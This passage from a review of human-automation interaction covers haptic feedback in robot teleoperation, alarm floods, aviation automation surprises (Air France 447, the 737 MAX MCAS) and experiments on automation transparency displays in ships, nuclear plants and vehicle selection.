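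| Containers dropped | 5.80 | 3.35 | No |
| Awareness rating (higher is better) | 3.25 | 4.15 | Yes |
| Physical demand (lower is better) | 5.45 | 4.35 | Yes |
| Preference rank (1 is best) | 2.35 | 1.50 | No |

"Clear" here means that the difference between these two signals remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The coded signals therefore made people feel more aware of what was going on, although this finding relies on self-ratings. The evidence that the signals reduced mistakes is only suggestive. Mental demand did not differ significantly between the four kinds of feedback.

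Prior practice may have given the coded signals an advantage. Twelve of the 20 participants had taken part in the first experiment, which used only coded signals, so they were familiar with the wristband before they tried the realistic fingertip pressure.

### Do the tasks explain the difference?

The tasks explain part of the difference. Someone rolling a peg always needs to know its position to decide where to put the finger next. Someone holding a container while working with the other hand mostly needs to know when it starts to slip. One participant said they stopped noticing the constant pressure on their fingertips after a while, and another said they could respond to the wristband without looking.

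The signals themselves explain at least as much. The realistic signal in Huang and colleagues' experiment was pressure over the whole fingertip. The simplest display in Kota and colleagues' experiment, which raised all the domes together, was similar and also did little for peg-rolling. Pressure shows how hard the gripper is squeezing, but not whether an object is sliding sideways. The wristband could show sliding because the software worked out from the simulation when the container was slipping.

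The coded signal gave operators crucial information about slipping that the realistic one left out. The experiment shows that a message about slipping can be more useful than a realistic sensation without it, but not that coding is better than a full sense of touch. To test that, researchers would need to add a realistic sensation of slipping and compare the result with the wristband in the two-handed task.

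The simulation also gave the software exact information about every contact. A real robot has to estimate slip from imperfect sensors, so it would sometimes miss a slip or report one that had not happened. Operators might then trust the wristband less, or trust it when they should not.

Having two warnings at once also caused problems, even though these operators had only two things to watch. One participant sometimes broke the cube in one hand because the container in the other started to vibrate. Another found it needlessly stressful when both grippers flashed red in the version with coloured warnings.

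### Too many alarms at Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had far more to watch on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close, so cooling water kept escaping. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded the alarms eventually fell more than two hours behind. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, criticised the control room for having no way to suppress unimportant alarms.

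If an operator needs five seconds to read and understand an alarm, 100 alarms take more than eight minutes, and by then the first ones are out of date. A single fault can set off this many because it disturbs many parts of a plant. Pressure, temperature, water level and flow each trigger a separate alarm when they cross their limits. So the number of alarms depends more on how many instruments the plant has than on how many things have gone wrong.

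Every alarm in an alarm flood is a coded signal, and the flood happens because nobody coded the alarms together. It is therefore weak evidence against giving operators raw signals, though people sometimes cite it that way. A person can often take in a dozen needles on a panel at a glance if they all sit at the same angle when readings are normal, which nobody can do with a dozen buzzers.

One coded signal, a light on the control panel, did particular harm. It went out when the system sent the relief valve an electrical command to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for more than two hours.

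An obvious way to reduce a flood of alarms is to suppress those that merely follow from a known cause. If someone has switched off a pump, the software can silence the low-flow alarm. But the operator could then miss a second cause of low flow, such as a broken pipe. Huang and colleagues' wristband applies the same approach on a small scale by replacing a stream of force readings with a few messages, and their results suggest that it can help people divide their attention. The wristband covers only two grippers and a handful of known events, however, which is a much easier case than a power station.

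### A rule for filtering

All these cases suggest a rule. A filter gives the operator the same signal for several different conditions of the machine. It is safe if the operator should do the same thing in all of them. In symbols, let s be the condition of the machine, g(s) everything the operator receives, and a(s) the right action. Then for any two conditions:

if g(s₁) = g(s₂), then a(s₁) = a(s₂)

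The signal also has to arrive in time for the operator to act. The rule applies to all the signals the operator receives, taken as a whole, so a designer can remove a vibration from the steering wheel if the seat or the display gives the driver the same information.

Coarse and smooth asphalt pass this test, because a driver should drive the same way on both if they have the same grip. Dry asphalt and ice fail it, so the driver needs a sign of the difference. The light at Three Mile Island also fails, because it was off whether the valve had closed or stuck open. So does the reactor's temperature gauge when an automatic valve masks a blocked pipe.

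The rule also helps explain the robot experiments. A few messages can't tell the operator how far to move when the right action varies continuously, as in rolling a peg, but they may be enough when there are only a few possible actions, such as loosening the grip or putting a container down. A realistic signal can also fail. Fingertip pressure feels much the same whether a container is secure or starting to slip, even though those conditions need different responses.

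### A failure nobody foresaw

To use this rule, a designer has to list the conditions the machine might be in, and the list will be incomplete. Suppose a carmaker tests its steering filter on every common road surface and finds that drivers lose nothing they need, but nobody thinks to test it with a wheel that is working loose. Without the filter, the steering wheel would shake and most drivers would pull over. The filter removes the shaking as if it came from rough asphalt. The rule fails here because the designer never compared the right action for a rough road with the right action for a loose wheel.

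The main advantage of unfiltered feedback is that it can alert people to problems the designers didn't anticipate. A steering shaft carries the vibration of a loose wheel to the driver even though no engineer planned for it. The driver may not know what the vibration means, but can tell that it is new.

The driver doesn't have to feel every vibration, because the software can monitor what it filters out. It could record how strongly the steering normally shakes at each speed, compare this with the current vibration, and alert the driver when the difference is unusually large. It could detect this change without being programmed to recognize a loose wheel. Bainbridge and Norman wanted automatic controllers to do much the same.

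The rule therefore has a second part. A designer should remove part of a signal only if the software monitors that part for unusual changes or the operator can still notice them in some other way. For the loose wheel, either would probably be enough. The driver might still feel the shaking through the seat, although a very smooth suspension would weaken that signal too.

Monitoring can only detect changes in what the machine measures. If a fault develops slowly, the software may come to treat it as normal, unless engineers compare the readings with a fixed record from when the car was new. Alerts also add to the alarms that operators have to handle. If every part of a large plant had its own "something unusual" message, a single fault could set off dozens of them and overwhelm the operators, as alarms did at Three Mile Island.

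Operators also can't work out what to do just from an alert that something is unusual. A driver can usually stop and look at the wheels, but a pilot or surgeon often has to find the cause while continuing to fly or operate. Their interface should let them turn off the filter and feel or see the original signal, so the designer has to keep that signal available even if operators rarely ask for it.

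## Why automation surprises the people supervising it

An autopilot, unlike a steering filter, can change what it is doing in the middle of a flight, so the operator has to keep track of the automation as well as the machine. Most automation has several modes, which are settings that determine how it responds to the same input. In one airliner cockpit, for example, pilots enter either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, and the mode determines which one the number means. An angle of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as a rate of 2,500 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind could descend four times as fast as intended.

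An automation surprise happens when the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected.

### How a surprise develops

A climb in a Boeing 737-300 shows the usual sequence:

1. The pilot sets a climb of 3,000 feet per minute and expects the aircraft to keep climbing at that rate.
2. The climb is too steep for the available power, so the aircraft slows down. To protect the airspeed, the automation switches by itself to a mode that lets the rate of climb vary.
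3. A few letters change on the flight display. The pilot is talking to a controller and doesn't look at them.
4. The aircraft now climbs at, say, 1,000 feet per minute. After two minutes it is 4,000 feet lower than the pilot expects, and it misses a height that the controller asked for.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude from their own studies, incident reports and accident investigations that crews seldom learn from the displays that the automation isn't doing what they expect. They usually find out when the aircraft flies through an altitude or fails to start descending, which may leave too little time to recover. The risk is highest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew doesn't fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

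### Four causes

In the 737 climb, the mode changed without anyone commanding it. Pilots can also cause a change without realising it, because the same action has different effects at different moments. An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after it entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by pointing its nose down. According to Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, the pilot probably triggered this mode by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The same selection a little earlier would not have triggered it. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to speed up from idle and prevent the crash.

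Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as the automatic valve did in the clogged reactor. Suppose a failing engine pulls an aircraft to one side with a force d, and the autopilot can correct for any force up to a limit L. While d is below L, the correction equals d and the aircraft flies straight, so its path looks the same whether d is 10 or 90 per cent of L. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot when d is 90 per cent of L, the uncorrected force jumps from zero to 0.9L. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control".

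In other cases, a failure removes a protection that the crew relies on. The envelope protection on an Airbus A330 normally prevents a stall, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. If the computers detect that the speed readings are unreliable, they switch to a set of rules called alternate law, which lacks this protection, and the passive stick gives no sign of the change. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) also describes a 2008 A320 accident in which the crew improvised a demonstration of the protection. The sensors that should have triggered it were blocked, and the crew lost control.

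Finally, warnings can contradict one another. In 1996, an Aeroperu Boeing 757 took off from Lima with adhesive tape over the static pressure sensors it needed to calculate speed and altitude. During the descent, the crew received an overspeed warning while the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn that they were close to a stall. They asked the controller for their altitude, but the controller's figure came from the same faulty system. After about half an hour, the aircraft hit the sea. The radio altimeter, which measures height directly, had been giving useful readings, but the crew had no easy way to tell which instruments shared the fault.

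### Surprises reported by airline pilots

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Earl Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots had found that the automation still surprised about 55 per cent of those with more than a year's experience, and about 20 per cent said there were modes they didn't understand. The 737 pilots gave broadly similar answers.

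Sarter and Woods also asked pilots for specific incidents. The pilots described 28 uncommanded mode changes, most often the one in the climb example, and 38 problems with how the system calculated climbs and descents. In one case, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they hadn't changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

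Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore good evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur but poor evidence of how often they do.

The researchers also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 across a total of 15 simulator sessions. The crews mastered the basic operations in the first few sessions. Near the end of training, many could describe what the system did on a normal flight but still couldn't work out what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

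### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested this more directly by having 20 pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had airline experience with this kind of cockpit, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what the participants did and asked them questions during quiet periods.

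Most pilots handled the routine tasks without difficulty. Rare situations were much harder:

- **Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step when they described what they would do. Of the four who included it, one didn't know why it was necessary.
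- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** A controller might ask for a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots could name all three ways to leave the mode, and seven couldn't name any.
- **Losing the glideslope.** This radio beam guides the aircraft down to the runway. When it failed, the pointer and guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

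The glideslope result is the clearest evidence of poor feedback, because the only sign on the main display was that something had disappeared. The takeoff result has more to do with knowledge. When the researchers asked how the throttle worked, three of the 16 pilots knew, but they had not applied that knowledge to the takeoff.

Experience made little difference to these three problems, which makes sense because airline pilots rarely meet such situations and can avoid the modes they don't understand. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If many pilots are unaware of such gaps in their knowledge, surveys will underestimate the problem.

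However, every pilot used the same cockpit, so the experiment can't show how much a better display would have helped. Asking pilots to describe an abandoned takeoff is also an imperfect test of what they would do in one, because a pilot who felt the throttles push forward might well hold them back.

### Vibration cues for mode changes

Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested a different form of feedback in *Good Vibrations*. Pilots in a simulator had to notice uncommanded mode changes while doing other visual tasks. One group had only the usual visual indication, a second felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both.

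Pilots with only the visual indication detected about 83 per cent of the changes. Both groups that received vibration detected nearly all of them and responded faster. The vibration did not interfere with the visual tasks, and it worked just as well when those tasks were demanding.

A pilot with an 83 per cent chance of noticing each uncommanded mode change has only about a 16 per cent chance of noticing all of them on a flight with ten. The detection rate could be lower on a real flight, where pilots aren't taking part in an experiment about mode changes.

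The vibration was coded feedback. It signaled that a mode had changed, but the pilots still had to know what the new mode would do. It would help the pilot in the climb example, who only needs a reason to look at the display, more than someone who sees the new mode and misunderstands it. Pilots can respond wrongly even to a strong vibration. In the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, the stick shaker warned of a stall, and the captain responded with inputs that made the aircraft stall.

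### China Airlines 006, 1985

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines pulled the nose to the right. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, but it could not use the rudder, the surface on the tail that normally corrects this kind of pull. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. It fell 31,500 feet and was severely damaged before the crew recovered it.

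Norman uses the accident as an example of automation silently compensating for a problem until the crew has too little time to find the cause. This is partly right, but the crew knew the engine had lost power, and the flight engineer was trying to restart it. They did not realise how much the autopilot was correcting, or how little more it could correct.

No instrument or alert showed the crew this directly. The control wheel's position did indicate it, because the autopilot was turning the wheel, but nobody acted on it. After the aircraft rolled over in cloud, the attitude indicators correctly showed an extreme bank, and the crew thought the instruments had failed. The reading made no sense to them because they had missed everything that led up to it.

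Better feedback would probably have changed the outcome. The problem took minutes to develop, and the remedy was simply to press the left rudder pedal. An alert such as "autopilot near roll limit" would have pointed to the problem while there was still time. A more prominent wheel might not have been enough, since the captain was watching the falling airspeed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put more weight on the crew in its 1986 report. It gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. If the captain had followed the usual practice of applying rudder after an engine failure, there would have been no large imbalance to discover. But the autopilot made applying rudder seem less urgent, because the aircraft kept flying straight without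 rudder input.

### Air France 447, 2009

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law. The times in the table come from BEA's report and are counted from the disconnection.

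| Time (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again. |
| 0:46 | A continuous stall warning begins. The pilot flying continues to pull up. |
| about 1:00 | All three speed displays agree. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. |
| 1:40 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled. |
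| about 2:12 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the warning starts again. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The stall warning depended on sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. Its designers made it ignore these sensors when all measured speeds were below 60 knots, because slow air can give false readings. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speeds fell below this limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds rose above 60 knots and the warning came back. For a moment, lowering the nose appeared to cause the stall and pulling up appeared to cure it. The pattern was not consistent, though, since the warning restarted ten times and BEA linked two of the restarts to the pilot pulling up.

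The blocked tubes had also weakened the earlier warnings. The angle that triggers the warning is larger at low speeds. Falsely low speed readings probably raised it to about 10 degrees, which cut the first warnings short. The non-flying pilot responded, "What is that?"

The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, made things worse. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, but they came back whenever two readings seemed to agree. Before the failure they had guided the crew to hold altitude, but they came back in a mode that commanded a climb, first at 6,000 feet per minute and then at 1,400. Nobody had selected this mode, and neither pilot mentioned it. The bars showed the 1,400-foot climb during about 49 of the 54 seconds for which the stall warning sounded continuously. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to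 follow them.

The crew received no message that their airspeeds were unreliable and had no display of the angle measured by the stall sensors. A list of faults showed them a maximum speed but no minimum. The non-flying pilot couldn't easily see or feel how hard the other was pulling, because the sidesticks were not linked.

The crew missed or misread other signals. A voice said "stall" over and over, and the aircraft shook. The pilot flying may have taken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed, since he later said, "I have the impression we have speed," and reduced the thrust to idle. The altitude alert had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. BEA cites research showing that people under heavy workload can fail to notice a sound, especially if it conflicts with what they see.

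Better feedback might have saved the aircraft, especially if it had come before the stall. Keeping the stall warning on might have helped the captain, who came back just before it stopped. But the crew had already heard it for 54 seconds without lowering the nose, and by then recovery was doubtful. If the flight director had stayed off and the crew had received a clear message to distrust the speeds and hold a set pitch and thrust, they would have had a simple task and no misleading bars to follow. This seems more likely than not to have prevented the stall, but the pilot began to pull up within seconds, probably partly from shock, so it might not have been enough.

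### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor detected a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots use the same surface to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

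On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, over about nine seconds. It stopped when the pilots trimmed the nose back up, but started again five seconds after they released the switch. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who used less opposite trim. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

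Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and no light or message showed when it was active. The aircraft was also supposed to alert pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but on most of the fleet the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

When MCAS moved the stabiliser, two large trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turned noisily and the control column became very heavy. But another system often turned the same wheels during normal flight, so movement alone was not alarming. Pilots also learned to recognise a trim fault as continuous movement, whereas MCAS kept stopping and restarting. Pulling back on the column stopped nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. Meanwhile, the false reading shook the captain's column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings.

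The wheel fails the rule for filtering because it gave pilots much the same signal for normal trimming as for a fault that required them to cut power to the trim motor. Simply adding a sound would not have solved this. Twenty years earlier, Woods and Sarter had cited a warning that sounds whenever the trim moves as an example of feedback that may give too much information. They wanted displays to indicate when automation was taking extreme action or competing with the pilot for a control surface, and either description would have fitted MCAS.

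The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to unintended MCAS movements. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator but left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off, and those warnings made the fault hard to recognise.

A message such as "MCAS active: angle sensors disagree", together with an explanation in the manual, would plausibly have saved Lion Air 610. It is less clear that better feedback would have prevented the second accident, the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Boeing had already told airlines how to respond to the fault, and the crew switched off the trim motor as instructed. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand, and after they restored power to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Clearer feedback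 could have given the crew more time, but by then they needed a way to move the stabiliser.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS software compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also made the alert for disagreement between the sensors work on every aircraft. The limits on MCAS probably matter more than the alert, because they protect the aircraft even if the crew never understands the fault.

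### Training and procedures

Investigators and manufacturers often explain these accidents by what the crew did wrong, and good evidence supports them. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut power to the trim motor, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and reached Jakarta. In the Ethiopian accident, the crew left the engines at takeoff thrust, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. The NTSB and BEA both thought Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's actions.

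Air France 447 offers even stronger evidence that poor feedback can't be the whole explanation. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, simulated roughly the first 50 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. It found that without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have slowly rolled left but stayed close to its altitude. BEA also studied 17 similar failures of the speed readings, in which the crews coped and survived to describe what happened.

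But confusion was widespread in those 17 cases. The crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation. When many crews misread the same signal, the problem is probably the signal or the training they share.

In this case the training was certainly weak. It taught the three Air France pilots a procedure for unreliable airspeed but not how to recognise when they needed it. All three had practised it in an exercise set shortly after takeoff, in normal law and with no fault messages. The real failure happened at 35,000 feet, in alternate law, with a screen full of messages.

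Better training would probably have helped in all three cases, and airlines can introduce it without waiting for a new cockpit. But pilots don't have enough training time to practise every combination of modes and faults. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. When airlines found a better way to teach, competition pushed them to shorten the course instead of teaching more.

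Learning on the job also depends on feedback. A pilot who never notices a mode change can't learn from it, and one who avoids an unfamiliar mode may never discover what they don't know about it. The Lion Air pilots couldn't have learned about MCAS through any amount of practice while it was missing from their manuals. Training, like alarms, works best for situations that somebody has thought to include. For faults that neither the trainers nor the designers anticipated, pilots need to see what the automation is doing and be able to overpower it.

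## Displays that show what the automation is doing and why

A vibration on the wrist can alert a pilot to a mode change, but the pilot still has to find out what the automation will do. Automation transparency means designing displays that show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. In the 737 climb, a transparent display might have read "Climbing at 1,000 ft/min to keep airspeed; will be 4,000 ft low in two minutes" instead of just changing a few letters.

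Engineers in other fields use "transparency" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe automation that works so smoothly in the background that the operator doesn't notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing through" automation, as distinct from "seeing into" it. They give MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software, as an example. Boeing considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure indicator for another trim system.

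### The three-level model

The best-known framework for designing these displays comes from research for the US military by Chen and colleagues, who proposed it in 2014. They expanded it in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). Its levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

- **Level 1** covers the automation's current state, goals and plans.
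- **Level 2** covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

In Endsley's scheme, each level builds on the one below, but a designer can include any of Chen and colleagues' levels without the others. For example, a display could show where a ship is predicted to be in ten minutes without explaining why the ship is turning.

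A display that shows the automation's reasons lets the operator correct them. Suppose a route planner avoids a bridge because its map lists the bridge as closed, and the operator has just heard that it reopened. If the display gives the closed bridge as the reason for the detour, the operator can tell the planner to ignore the closure. Otherwise, the operator may never realise that a shorter route is available.

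### A worked example at sea

Someone ashore is supervising a ship that steers itself around other traffic. Another ship is 9 nautical miles away and coming straight towards it, and both are travelling at 15 knots. The software plans a 12-degree turn to starboard (right). The table shows a display for this situation, based on the radar screen that van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues designed for a head-on encounter (*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*).

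| Level | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| 1. What the automation is doing | "GW" for "give way", the 12-degree turn, and the current and next speeds |
| 2. Why | The oncoming ship in red, marked "HO" for "head-on"; a second ship in orange that affects the turn; a ring showing where there is room to manoeuvre |
| 3. What will happen | The planned track for the next 18 minutes; a closest approach of 0.9 miles, or 0.5 to 1.3 miles if the other ship turns by up to 5 degrees |

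The track and symbols come from van de Merwe and colleagues' design, while the distances and their range were added for this example. The ship travels 4.5 miles in 18 minutes. The sine of 12 degrees is about 0.21, so the turn moves the ship about 0.9 miles to one side, which is also the distance between the ships when they pass.

With only the first row, the supervisor would know that the ship was turning but not whether it was turning far enough. The range in the last row could also change the supervisor's decision. If company rules require at least half a mile, 0.9 miles looks sufficient, but a small turn by the other ship could use up the whole margin.

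Van de Merwe and colleagues organised their own display differently, putting the decision first, then the analysis, then the input data, such as sensor status. They reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. Their basic version includes the planned track, which could count as a plan (level 1) or a prediction (level 3). Skraaning and colleagues criticise the three-level model for this kind of ambiguity. Designers have put the same information at different levels, so two experiments on "level 2 transparency" may have tested different things.

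### Explaining why the ship didn't do something else

A supervisor may also want to know why the ship is making this turn instead of another. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that answers this question. Their software gives each possible manoeuvre a cost for collision risk, for breaking the rules of navigation, for leaving the planned course, and so on. It adds these up and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total:

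total cost = f₁ + f₂ + … + f₇

To explain its choice, the software compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative and finds the score that improved most, where lower scores are better. Suppose the turn scores 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the course, a total of 5, while going straight on scores 9 and 0. The biggest improvement is in collision risk, so the display compares the closest approach on the two routes, which means more to a navigator than a score.

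The explanation is brief because it leaves out everything that counts against the chosen manoeuvre, such as the detour in this example. It also relies on the same data as the decision, so if the other ship's position is wrong in the data, the software will recommend the wrong turn and give a convincing reason for it. The study could not test this because its simulation gave the software perfect information about other ships.

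Jose and colleagues tested the display with four experienced officers. It seemed to help them understand the system's aims and was most useful when several ships were involved, but it could also add to their workload. Four people are enough to find problems with a design but not to establish that it makes supervision safer.

### Three experiments in nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency with licensed crews operating a simulator of an entire nuclear plant.

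In the first two experiments, the displays showed what automation was doing to individual parts of the plant. The automation included controllers, which hold a value such as a water level steady; interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met; limitations and protections, which keep equipment within safe bounds; and automatic programs for individual components.

This kind of automation can easily confuse an operator. If an interlock stops a pump from starting, for instance, the operator presses the button, nothing happens, and the operator can't tell whether the pump is broken or a valve is closed. A display that marks the pump "blocked: inlet valve closed" shows both the cause and the remedy. In both experiments, crews performed better with transparent displays.

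In the third experiment, the automation carried out the steps of operating procedures that a crew member would otherwise perform, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The researchers did not find the same benefits. They concluded that transparency can make up for the hidden effects of automation on individual components, but warned designers not to assume that it also works for automation that acts as an agent.

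The difference could come from the automation itself. When a pump is blocked, the operator has one question, which a short message can answer. An operator checking an agent that is working through a procedure has to know which step it has reached, whether that step suits the state of the plant, and whether the procedure is still the right one. Listing the steps on a display may not make those judgements any easier.

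But the displays also differed. An operator who has to look away from the plant to read about the agent may lose as much as they gain. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment at Halden in Norway as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the same procedure automation with its actions shown on the main plant displays. Until then, the third experiment is a good reason for caution but does not prove that transparency fails for agents.

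### Thirty-four ship navigators

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes a larger test of the ship display with 34 navigators. The navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, using four versions of the display that showed different amounts of the system's decisions, reasoning and input data.

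Navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays and did not report a higher workload. The system's reasoning was harder to understand in complex traffic, and the more transparent displays made up for that difficulty. But when the display included the reasoning, navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do.

Whether the extra time matters depends on the situation. Two ships approaching each other at 15 knots each close half a mile a minute, so in an extra ten seconds they get less than a tenth of a mile closer. The pilots in Wolfert's takeoff trials had only a few seconds to prevent a tailstrike and would not have had time to read an explanation.

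The experiment tested how well navigators understood the system, but they may not act on that understanding. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found that navigators preferred displays that helped them foresee what would happen. But these displays did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. A supervisor who finds the planned track clear and plausible may let the ship follow it.

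### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested whether people act differently when they can see the automation's reasoning. In each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and allow for conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

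The basic display showed how much weight the program gave each factor. The transparent display also showed the score the program had calculated for each vehicle, the conditions it had included, and how much each condition had changed the score. When the program made a mistake, the mistake was visible on the screen as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

With the transparent display, students accepted good advice more often, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the program more. They did not reject bad advice more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general.

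A short calculation shows how both parts of this result can be true. If the advice is right a fraction r of the time, and people accept a fraction H of the good advice and reject a fraction C of the bad, then

share of correct choices = rH + (1 − r)C

Suppose 75 per cent of the automation's advice is correct (r), and people follow 80 per cent of the correct advice (H) and reject 60 per cent of the incorrect advice (C). They then choose correctly 75 per cent of the time. If transparency raises H to 86 per cent and C stays the same, they choose correctly 79.5 per cent of the time but still follow 40 per cent of the incorrect advice.

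The formula also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safety supervisor, who is there to catch the automation's mistakes. If the automation is right 99 per cent of the time, a supervisor who goes from catching 60 per cent of its mistakes to catching all of them raises overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

The students may have missed mistakes partly because of how the display showed them. When the program ignored the rain, the only sign in its graph was a missing rain symbol. The pilots who were slow to notice the lost glideslope in Sarter and Woods's simulator had a similar problem. But the program's other mistakes appeared as wrong numbers, so missing symbols can't be the whole explanation.

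The study also tested whether showing the program's confidence helps. Half the students saw each recommendation labelled either "highly confident", which meant the advice was right 90 per cent of the time, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60 per cent. The labels made no overall difference. When the program was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good.

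Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still worth following unless you can check it, so suspicion alone doesn't help. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on ice forming on aircraft, confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it.

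Telling people to check more carefully doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust did not match the automation's performance got a message telling them to take their time and check the display. Transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, but the messages did not improve accuracy.

Time pressure makes people less accurate even with a transparent display. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made in 25 seconds with decisions made in 12. Transparency improved accuracy, but it did not offset the harm from having less time.

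### Why the reviews disagree

These mixed results help explain why reviews of the research reach different conclusions. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 articles. Overall, the review found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

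*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) also reports benefits. The 2024 study of uncrewed vehicles cites it among reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without added time or workload.

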